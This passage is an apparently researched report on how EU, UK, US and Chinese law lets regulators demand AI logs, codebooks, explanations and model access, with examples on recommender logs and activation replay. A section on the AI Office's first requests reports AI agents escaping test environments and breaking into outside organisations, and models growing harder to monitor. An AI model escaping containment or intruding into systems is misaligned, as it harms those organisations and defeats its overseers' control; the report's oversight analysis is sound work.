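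In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and it is not yet clear how far the duties extend to those answers. The DSA is even less likely to cover the bank's payment agent, because the Commission designated ChatGPT and not the models that OpenAI sells through its API. The DSA is still a useful model for AI regulation because it has separate rules for handing over data, making data understandable and explaining algorithms.

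### Data, explanations and inspections

The compliance company Prighter reproduces the main provisions in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* and *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*:

| Article | Operative words | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 40(1) and 40(4) | "access to data" | The Commission and the national regulator; researchers whom that regulator has vetted |
| 40(3) | "explain the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of algorithmic systems | The Commission and the national regulator |
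| 69 | "access to and explanations on" IT systems, algorithms and data-handling, among other things | The Commission, during an inspection |
| 72 | "access to, and explanations relating to, its databases and algorithms" | The Commission, when it monitors compliance |

Article 40(1) of the DSA requires companies to produce data. According to *DSA Recital 96*, this can include information on the accuracy and testing of recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. Article 40(3) requires companies to explain how their systems work in general. It does not mention records, so a company could comply without helping anyone read a log. OpenAI could explain how it trained and tested ChatGPT, but not all of the logic the model learned.

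During an inspection under Article 69, officials can ask staff to explain particular documents. They could, for example, ask an engineer what a field in a log means. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023) allows them to record the answer. If the engineer was not authorised to speak for the company, the company can correct the answer, but the original stays in the file.

The Commission can use its monitoring power in Article 72 without conducting an inspection. An explanation "relating to" a database should include what its columns mean. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission specify the technical interface and search the company's databases with its own queries. The publishers suing OpenAI lacked that power and had to rely on OpenAI to search its training data. The EU's AI Act now has similar wording for AI systems, in *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement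 powers of the AI Office*.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can treat a file as not received if it is "inoperable or unusable". A log full of undocumented codes is arguably unusable. But the same list of defects includes viruses and invalid electronic signatures, so the drafters were probably thinking of files that don't open. The regulation requires a "faithful translation" only for supporting documents that are not in an official EU language.

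### Codebooks for researchers

The DSA's clearest duty to explain data benefits researchers rather than regulators. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator can order a company to give vetted researchers its internal data. The research must concern risks to EU society, such as harm to children or elections, or the company's efforts to reduce them. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge.

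In July 2025 the European Commission adopted the detailed rules, now Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050. Article 15(2) requires companies to supply "any additional information needed to access and understand the requested data". Its examples are codebooks (which define each field and value), changelogs (which list what changed and when) and architectural documentation (which describes how the parts of a system fit together). A changelog would have helped the NTSB when airlines had altered their recorders' layouts after delivery.

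The wording describes what the researcher must be able to do, and the documents it mentions are only examples. If a company's engineers know what a field means, the company could therefore hardly refuse to define it on the grounds that nobody had written a codebook. As with US discovery, the duty probably does not require new research into a model's activations.

Companies must also publish a catalogue of the data that researchers can request, including its structure. The catalogue need not be complete, but it makes the right record easier to request, as a log schema held in escrow would.

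The coordinator chooses the method of access. It may have the company send the data to the researchers or put it in a secure environment where they can use it but not copy it. The environment's operator must show that it provides enough computing power for the project. Companies can suggest a method, but the coordinator does not have to accept it. Companies also can't restrict standard analytical tools in ways that may hinder the research, unless the coordinator's request explicitly allows it. This rule would have barred terms like Cybergenetics' offer of pen-and-paper inspection without a coordinator's approval.

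A company can ask the coordinator to change a request only if it does not have access to the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, including trade secrets. In either case, it must propose an alternative. Commercial considerations can justify a more secure method of access, but not an automatic refusal. If providing a codebook would create a significant vulnerability, the company must notify the coordinator and, where possible, offer other information.

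The regulation's preamble mentions encryption as a possible reason for lack of access to data, and says the coordinator should check whether the claim is justified and whether the lack of access is permanent. A company that encrypted the data itself and still has the key would struggle to pass that check.

The procedure is slow. The coordinator has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide whether to send the company a request. The company then has 15 days to object, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide on the objection. If the company still disagrees, it has five working days to propose mediation. The coordinator can decline, but if it agrees, the two sides have up to 20 working days to start mediation and 40 to finish it. A contested request could take about 33 weeks before the company has to hand over anything, even if no one misses a deadline. That delay may be tolerable for research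 on long-term risks, but it is far too long for investigating an incident if the developer deletes its copy of the conversation after 30 days.

Because these rules cover only Article 40(4), vetted researchers have a more explicit right to a codebook than the Commission does. The Commission could probably fix this without new legislation. Under Article 40(13), in the text published by the Council of the EU, it can set technical conditions for the data that companies give to regulators as well as to researchers, but it has so far done so only for researchers.

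### Researchers' experience so far

Researchers used to depend on data access that platforms offered voluntarily, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. Platforms could also withdraw that access. Twitter ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026).

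The campaign group AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests under the new right to internal data the week it took effect in October 2025. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google and read its AI-written summaries. In September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was using this right to investigate the summaries' effect on news sites, but they did not report what Google had supplied.

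One obstacle is that the DSA never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by treating data as predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised numbers. A count of how many people saw a video can be readable but useless to someone who needs the log behind it. A right to codebooks therefore helps little if the company can provide a summary instead of the record.

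On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Researchers could no longer access data independently, and X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The other two breaches concerned misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising database. The Commission gave X 90 working days to address the advertising and research problems.

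The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But the case against X concerned data already visible to the public, which researchers can request under a different paragraph, Article 40(12), so it did not test the codebook rule.

### An accurate explanation and an unreadable log

Suppose a video app shows a 14-year-old a video that promotes extreme dieting, and the Commission asks how the recommender works. The company gives an accurate explanation. The system first removes videos marked "adults only" from children's feeds. For each remaining video, it predicts the probability that the user will watch to the end and the probability that the user will report it. It subtracts three times the second probability from the first and shows the videos with the highest scores.

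The log entry for the dieting video reads "a=0.10, b=0.40, m=2". If a is the probability of a report and b the probability of watching to the end, the score was 0.40 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.10. If the two are reversed, the score was 0.10 − 3 × 0.40 = −1.10, and the app probably showed a video that its formula had ranked near the bottom. The code m=2 might mean that a moderator had approved the video or that it was for adults only. The company has met its duty to explain, but the Commission still can't tell whether a safeguard failed.

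A codebook with three definitions would settle this. If m=2 means "adults only", the filter should have removed the video but did not. The explanation is still useful, because without it the Commission would not know that the filter existed. Neither the codebook nor the explanation would show why the filter failed, so the Commission would have to ask the company's engineers.

The Commission therefore could not use Article 40(3) to get the definitions it needs. It would have to request the codebook as data under Article 40(1), ask staff about it during an inspection, or order an explanation of the database under Article 72. A vetted researcher who had obtained the same log would be entitled to the definitions without a separate order.

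### Gatekeepers and UK regulators

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", large companies such as Google and Apple that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 21 lets the Commission require access to a company's data and algorithms, along with information about testing and "explanations of them". These explanations cover the data as well as the algorithms, so the Commission could obtain a log and the meaning of its fields with a single written request. Article 23, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, gives inspectors much the same powers as Article 69 of the DSA.

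ChatGPT does not currently fall under the DMA, which has no category for generative AI. But the DMA covers search engines, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the new DSA designation makes it more plausible that the Commission will one day treat ChatGPT as a gatekeeper.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, several ways to get an explanation. Ofcom can send an information notice that requires a company to "obtain or generate" information, so the video app could not refuse to define its log fields just because it had no codebook. With at least seven days' notice, Ofcom can also require a company to let it watch remotely while an algorithm runs or staff perform a test.

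Ofcom can also commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the company must pay and assist. This would help a regulator with few engineers. During an investigation, Ofcom can require individuals to attend an interview and give explanations.

The Online Safety Act also makes it an offence to answer an information notice with encrypted material in order to stop Ofcom from understanding it. The offence requires that intent, so a deployer that handed over encrypted reasoning text because it had no key would probably not commit it. The developer might not either, if it had encrypted the text long before to stop rivals from copying its model. The Act mainly covers services that let users share content or search the web, so it would not apply to the bank's payment agent.

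Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can require more than documents and interviews from certain large technology companies. It can require them to perform a specified demonstration or test, or to change how they normally operate so that it can observe the effects. The power covers companies that the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status" or is investigating for designation. When the CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025, it included the AI-written summaries but not the Gemini assistant.

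If the video app were subject to this power, the CMA could require the company to run the recommender on test accounts with known ages and videos with known restrictions, and see which log fields change. The FAA suggests a similar method for aircraft whose recorder documents are missing. Such tests can reconstruct part of a codebook even if the company's own documents are wrong. They can also show how often the filter fails today, but not what happened in the original incident, unless the company can still replay it.

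### Metadata and personal data

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, comes closest to a general duty to supply format documentation. It covers connected products, such as cars, tractors and smart thermostats, and the software services they depend on. Users are entitled to the data that a product generates, "including the relevant metadata necessary to interpret and use those data". If a tractor logs soil moisture in a column called "sm2", the manufacturer must therefore tell the farmer what the column records and in what units. Products put on the market after September 12, 2026 must also give users direct access to the data, where relevant and technically feasible.

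This right belongs to the user, who may own, rent or lease the product. The user can pass the data to a repair shop or another third party, but not to a DMA gatekeeper. As adopted in 2023, the Data Act also let public bodies demand data and metadata in cases of exceptional need, such as a public emergency. But public bodies, including regulators, could not use this power to investigate suspected offences.

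The Data Act covers virtual assistants insofar as they interact with a connected product, so a user could ask for the record of an assistant's command to a thermostat and for the meaning of the codes in that record. But the Act's preamble excludes information that a company derives from the data through substantial further investment, especially with complex proprietary algorithms. That probably includes much of what the model inferred about the user. The bank's agent falls outside the rule because it does not operate a connected product.

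The Data Act's less prominent rules on switching between cloud services could be more useful to the bank. They require providers to keep an online register of the data structures and formats in which customers can export their data. If a developer's API counts as a cloud service, which seems plausible, the bank could use the register to interpret its exported logs. But the right to export excludes the provider's trade secrets, and a developer would probably claim that its model's reasoning text is a trade secret.

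The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers the bank's agent because payments involve personal data. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on AI and data protection, explains that a data protection authority can order companies to provide "any information it requires for the performance of its tasks". This power extends to companies that process data for others, as the developer probably does for the bank. The authority could plausibly demand the meaning of in-3 from whichever company has the table. The GDPR does not prescribe the form of the documents, but they need to match the version of the system in use.

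Individuals have a narrower right under the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of how the check had used her personal data, and that a complex mathematical formula, however exact, would not be enough because she could not understand it. But a clear explanation may still not give her the means to read the company's records.

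An authority can use its GDPR powers only to enforce data protection law. It could ask why the agent used an inaccurate account number or disclosed a payment to a stranger, since both may involve misusing personal data. A financial regulator investigating the same payment would need its own power.

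## What AI laws let regulators demand

The EU's AI Act has unusually detailed rules on what an AI company must show a regulator. For high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets a loan, the Act relies mainly on logs and documentation. Its separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most agents, let the European Commission examine the model itself.

The Act puts most of these duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the current text). If a bank builds a loan agent on another company's model, the bank is the provider of the agent and that company is the provider of the model.

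### Logs of high-risk systems

The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but it doesn't list paying bills, so the bank's payment agent probably falls outside these rules. If the bank also had an agent that assessed loan applications, Article 12 would require that agent to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system, but the Act leaves most of their content and format to the provider and to technical standards. It specifies log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the start and end time of each use.

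Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Banks keep these logs with the other records that financial law requires, possibly for longer. Under Article 21, a provider must give an authority access to the logs it controls if the authority gives its reasons. The provider must also supply documents showing that the system complies, in a language the authority can easily understand. This requirement covers languages such as French or Polish and doesn't apply to codes.

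The Act contains a less direct duty to translate. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions that describe, where relevant, how deployers can "collect, store and interpret the logs". Under Article 21, an authority can ask for these instructions as part of the proof that the system complies. If the loan agent's log gives "r=7" as the reason for a refusal, the instructions should let a reader find out what 7 means.

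This works well when a bank buys a finished system. When the bank builds its own agent, it has to write the instructions itself, and it can't explain reasoning text that the model's developer has encrypted. Article 25 requires the bank and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply with the Act. The bank could use that agreement to get the text decrypted, but a small bank may have little bargaining power with a large developer.

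According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, authorities also get full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted tests based on the documentation and data or found them insufficient. US tax law takes a similar approach to tax software. Article 74 does not mention the model's weights.

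General EU product rules, which the AI Act adopts, also let regulators demand technical specifications and reverse-engineer a product. A log schema is arguably a technical specification. Reverse-engineering could reveal an undocumented format, as it did for OpenClaw.

If an authority still can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on models. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The bank's financial supervisor could use this route to get the loan agent's reasoning decrypted, but it must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The developer may have deleted its copy by then, so the supervisor should attach the encrypted text from the bank's log to its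 request.

No authority can enforce the logging duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Explanations of a developer's own systems

The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems built by the same company as the model they run on, and over AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine under the DSA. With some exceptions, including for banks, the AI Office is the only authority that supervises these systems. It would supervise a payment agent that the developer sold directly to the public, but not one that the bank built.

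According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This should include what the codes in a system's logs mean, as with the DSA's similar wording on databases. The AI Office can also order a company to retain data, which would stop the company from deleting evidence on its usual schedule. During an inspection, officials can copy records and question staff about them. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares the inspection powers to those in competition law.

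The AI Office can ask for information by "simple request", which a company may ignore, or by decision, which is binding. It can fine a company that gives a misleading answer to a simple request. If a company has broken the Act, the AI Office can recover the full cost of investigating it, including staff and technical resources. This rule is clearer about who pays than most platform laws are, but it covers only companies found to be at fault.

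These powers only help to enforce duties that already apply. Until the high-risk rules take effect, those duties are mainly the Act's bans on certain uses of AI and its transparency rules.

### Requests and evaluations for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. If a model is classed as posing systemic risk, which depends largely on how much computing power was used to train it, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

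The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand the required documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. A log schema would qualify if the Commission needed it to read a relevant log.

The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate a model to assess compliance if the answers to information requests are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

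Article 101 allows fines for companies that refuse access or fail to answer an information request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

### The terms of access to a model

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The rules on access are in the four paragraphs of Article 2.

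Article 2(1) requires the Commission to specify the "technical means, tools, components, and conditions" of access, with a deadline. The Commission can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Slow access can make a test impractical. For example, evaluators might give a model 10,000 payment tasks, 20 times each, to see how often it guesses an account number. If the developer allows ten requests a minute, the 200,000 runs take almost 14 days, compared with less than three and a half hours at 1,000 requests a minute.

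Article 2(2) says what access may include, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation:

| Form of access | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| API | Testing how the model responds to chosen inputs |
| Internal access | Using the model as the developer's staff do, perhaps without the safeguards that customers encounter |
| Source code | Checking the software around the model |
| Weights | Replay and analysis of internals |
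| Hosting infrastructure | Examining the computers and software that run the model |
| Inspecting and modifying the "system state" while using the model | Probably reading activations, changing them and seeing how the output changes |

The regulation does not define "system state", but a model's activations are part of its state in the ordinary technical sense. Access may also include, among other things, "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The list mentions source code and weights separately, which suggests that the power to demand source code from providers of high-risk systems does not cover weights.

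The provider must make sure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation. This requirement would rule out a pen-and-paper inspection like the one Cybergenetics offered. It might also prevent a developer from handing over weights in a format that only its own software can load.

Article 2(3) lets the Commission make the provider switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could see the test questions might train its model to answer them. But without a log, the developer can't check whether a disputed result came from an evaluator's mistake, or trace what happened if someone misused the access to steal the weights. The Commission would be wise to keep its own log and show the developer the relevant parts afterwards.

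Article 2(4) requires the provider to give access without undue delay to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the work. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but could make recruitment difficult, because many people who know how to study the internals of large models probably work with developers.

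### Whether access includes interpretability tools

Suppose a developer has built a program for studying its model's activations, and the Commission wants to know whether the activations represented the model's uncertainty before it produced a made-up account number. The Commission could ask to use the program, ask for an engineer's help with it, or ask the developer to build a better one. The regulation does not mention interpretability, and no court has ruled on requests like these.

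The text gives good support for letting the Commission use the existing program. Article 2(1) refers to tools, and if the developer's researchers can run the program on the model, employee-level access would seem to include it. The right to inspect the system state would also be of little use without software that displays it. A developer that supplied billions of unlabelled numbers while its own staff used a program to sort them would arguably be imposing a technical constraint.

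The drafting history gives this reading a little support. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft under which the Commission would specify "technical means, components, and conditions". The final version added tools to this list. But Article 92 of the Act already mentioned tools, so the Commission may just have been matching the Act's wording.

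A developer could reply that Article 92 grants access to a model through tools, not access to the tools themselves, and that an interpretability program is a separate product rather than an element of the model. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of the Act but can't add a new duty to it. A developer could also point out that lawmakers expressly required "explanations" of AI systems in Article 75a but did not add that word to Article 92 in the same package of amendments.

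The Commission has the better argument for using an existing tool on the developer's own computers, because the wording about employees closely fits that case. Its claim to take away a copy is weaker, since it can inspect the model without one. Either way, a developer that invests in interpretability tools can be made to show the Commission more than one that doesn't, so the rule slightly discourages that investment.

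The regulation does not expressly require staff to help, but the Commission could argue that an undocumented program is a constraint on the evaluation and that the provider must supply a manual. It could also ask written questions under Article 91 if it needed the answers to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office invite the developer to a "structured dialogue" about its internal testing before requesting access, but the office cannot use that dialogue to compel an engineer to interpret the results.

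A duty to build the means of decoding is much harder to find in the text. The developer may have to do some engineering to provide access, such as writing an interface that outputs activations or adding enough capacity to run the tests, which is similar to exporting a database. But inventing a method to work out what the activations mean is research, and nothing in Article 2 requires the developer to know more about its model than it already does.

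### Records of a past incident

It is unclear whether the power to evaluate a model covers the records of what it did in a past incident.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act may let the Commission obtain conversation logs when it evaluates a model. An evaluation can assess whether a provider has met its obligations. Providers of models with systemic risk must document and report serious incidents, so the Commission may need the original logs to check whether they did. Access to the hosting infrastructure could also include the servers that store those logs. However, Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a transcript of a conversation is not part of a model. The Act gives the Commission a separate power to request information, which would be the natural way to get a transcript.

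The Commission can avoid the dispute by using Article 91 to obtain the logs and the decrypted reasoning, and Article 92 to replay the incident on the saved model. Both work only if the developer has kept the material. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and its investigative steps can restart that period, but the Act sets no minimum retention period for the conversation logs of general-purpose models. The AI Office's power to order retention under Article 75a covers only the AI systems it supervises, not the models themselves.

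The information must also concern compliance with the Act. Information about a wrong payment by the bank's agent would probably not qualify, because one such payment does not show a systemic risk. Information about an agent that breaks into other companies' computers would be much more likely to qualify.

Like the Commission's rules for the DSA, the implementing regulation treats an "inoperable or unusable" file as not received. The company gets a chance to fix the file. The regulation also leaves the same doubt about undocumented codes. It expressly requires "intelligible" information only in a company's written defence against the Commission's preliminary findings, though the Commission could easily have extended that requirement to the evidence.

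### The first requests under the EU rules

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which is confusing because Article 75a makes answering a simple request optional but Article 91 does not. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

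*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests from the EU. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The Commission has since focused on incidents from the summer in which AI agents broke into outside organisations. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In others, an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says the Commission sent requests after it found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

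In November the Commission asked for further information on the number of incidents, the effects in the EU and the changes each company had made to its safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This last question is closely related to the problem of unreadable records, because developers monitor a model partly by reading its reasoning text.

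Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether it applies to models that escape from testing. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this leaves a structural gap, because a model can do serious harm before its developer releases it.

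The Commission has two possible answers. First, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and these agents reached real systems, although the developers had not planned it. Second, the exclusion covers only activity before release, so it would not protect a developer testing a model already on the market. Whether either answer succeeds may depend on which version of the model was involved and when the developer released it, which the developer's own records should show.

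By early December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip into January (cited in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission can evaluate a model without opening proceedings, but public reports so far describe only requests for information, so the power to inspect weights and system state appears to be untested.

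Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, call for evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify it. Information requests have the same weakness, because the company chooses and writes the answer.

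### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so regulators there rely on general powers. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

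In consumer protection cases, the FTC normally uses a type of subpoena called a civil investigative demand. The demand can require a company to produce documents, write reports, answer questions and send people to testify. The FTC can therefore get explanations as well as records. If a company refuses to comply with the demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

Under the FTC's rules, a company must also follow the staff's instructions on how to produce electronic records. If there are no instructions, it can supply the records either as it ordinarily keeps them or in a reasonably usable form. A developer that ordinarily keeps its logs in undocumented codes could therefore hand them over in those codes, unless the FTC had asked for a more usable form.

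The FTC can require a developer to help make its records readable by adding one sentence to its demand. In past demands, it has defined electronically stored information to include the technical assistance or instructions needed to convert it into usable form. The same definition should require an AI developer to provide an existing table of event codes and, more arguably, to decrypt reasoning text. It would not require the developer to invent a way to interpret activations.

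The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it could act if the developer had advertised that its agents always check a payee's details and they didn't. It could not investigate an incident merely because its cause was relevant to AI safety. It has little authority over banks, but it can investigate the developer of the bank's model for such practices.

### US state laws and bills in Congress

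California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

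An incident report under SB 53 needs to include little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The state learns from the report that there is something to investigate but does not get the evidence. SB 53 gives officials no specific right to logs, keys or the model. The state attorney general, who enforces the law, would have to use general investigative powers to get them.

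New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The state is also creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The legislature's original version would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Those details would have been useful format documentation for test results, but they would not have made incident logs readable.

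Neither state law gives regulators nearly as much access to models as EU law does. But the state laws may cover some incidents that the AI Act excludes, since California's rules also cover risks from models that a developer uses only internally. Huxiu notes that an Illinois measure goes further by explicitly making development itself grounds for regulation.

A bill in Congress would come closer to the EU's approach. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to provide necessary materials on request, such as the system's code, training data, weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its training and architecture. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the system and would face a penalty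 of at least $1 million a day.

These materials would provide much of what is needed for replay. The list does not include logs, decryption keys or interpretability tools, but it only gives examples, so the department could still ask for them if the evaluation needed them. The request for "detailed information" could get the department a manual but would not clearly entitle it to an engineer's help.

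The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Mills describes a newer bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, introduced on September 24, 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### China's duty to assist inspectors

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 15, 2023. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections by the authorities. On request, they must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their rules for labelling it, and how their algorithms work. They must also provide "necessary" technical, data and other support.

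On its face, this is the broadest of these duties. Technical support could include format documentation, a reading tool, decryption or an engineer who explains the logs. Inspectors do not have to show that a particular document exists. The measures do not define what is necessary. A developer could argue that assistance means helping inspectors with what it has, not doing new research for them, but the text does not settle this.

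The measures protect trade secrets and personal information by requiring officials to keep them confidential, not by limiting what officials can request. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. An accident during internal testing of an unreleased model could therefore fall outside them, as it might in the EU.

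### The four duties compared

| Law and status in December 2026 | Produce | Translate | Explain | Build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems: from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes: logs, documentation and data; source code as a last resort | Partly: instructions for interpreting logs | Partly: documents that show compliance | Logging capability, but no new methods of interpretation |
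| EU, systems the AI Office supervises: powers in force, high-risk duties postponed | Yes | Probably, as an explanation relating to the system | Yes | No |
| EU, general-purpose models: in force, evaluations apparently untested | Yes: information and access to the model, potentially including weights | Probably, if needed for compliance or an evaluation; use of in-house tools disputed | Partly: answers about compliance | Perhaps an interface for access, but no new methods |
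| US, FTC demands: in use | Yes | Yes, if the demand asks for it | Yes: written answers and testimony | No |
| California, in force, and New York, from January 2027 | Limited: frameworks and incident reports | No | Limited: a short account of an incident | No |
| US, Hawley–Blumenthal bill: not law | Yes: code, data and weights | Partly: technical information and software to run the model | Partly: training and architecture | No |
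| China, generative AI measures: in force | Yes | Probably, as technical support | Yes: training data and algorithms | Unclear |

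## Reading a model's internal computations

The EU's rules may let the European Commission inspect a model's activations, and a US judge could plausibly let a plaintiff's expert run a saved model. The value of that access depends on whether anyone can recover and interpret the activations from the time of the incident.

### Why logs rarely contain activations

Take an illustrative model with 80 layers. For every token, each layer passes on a list of 8,192 numbers, and each number takes up two bytes. Saving one list per layer would require

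80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 megabytes per token. A 10,000-token session would produce 13 gigabytes. The text of that session takes up roughly 40 kilobytes, so the activations are over 300,000 times larger. A service with a million such sessions a day would need 13 petabytes of new storage daily, even without the further numbers that the model computes inside each layer.

Saving a small selection of activations would take much less storage. One layer's activations for the 500 tokens before a payment take up about 8 megabytes, so a developer could keep them for every payment above a certain size. But someone would have to choose the layer in advance, and some tools find a concept at one layer and miss it at another. Keeping the text and the model is more flexible, because investigators can then recompute whatever they need.

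### Replaying an incident

Investigators can replay an incident in two ways. They can feed the whole logged text, including the model's reasoning and every tool result, through the saved model and record the activations at each token. The model generates no text in this kind of replay, so the text can't diverge from the log. Alternatively, they can feed in the log up to some point and let the model continue from there, to see what it does.

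Even with the exact model version, settings and input, the recomputed numbers may differ slightly from the originals because computers round their results, so the order of addition can change a total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and must add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004 at each step and rounds it to 1.00, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

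The order of addition depends on the type and number of chips and on how many requests the server processes together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models under 12 combinations of these conditions, with random sampling switched off so that the model always chose the most probable token. In one example, the probability of "know" was 49.75% and that of "have" was 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once a single word differs, all the later text can differ too. On a set of competition maths problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared on that test when the model used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

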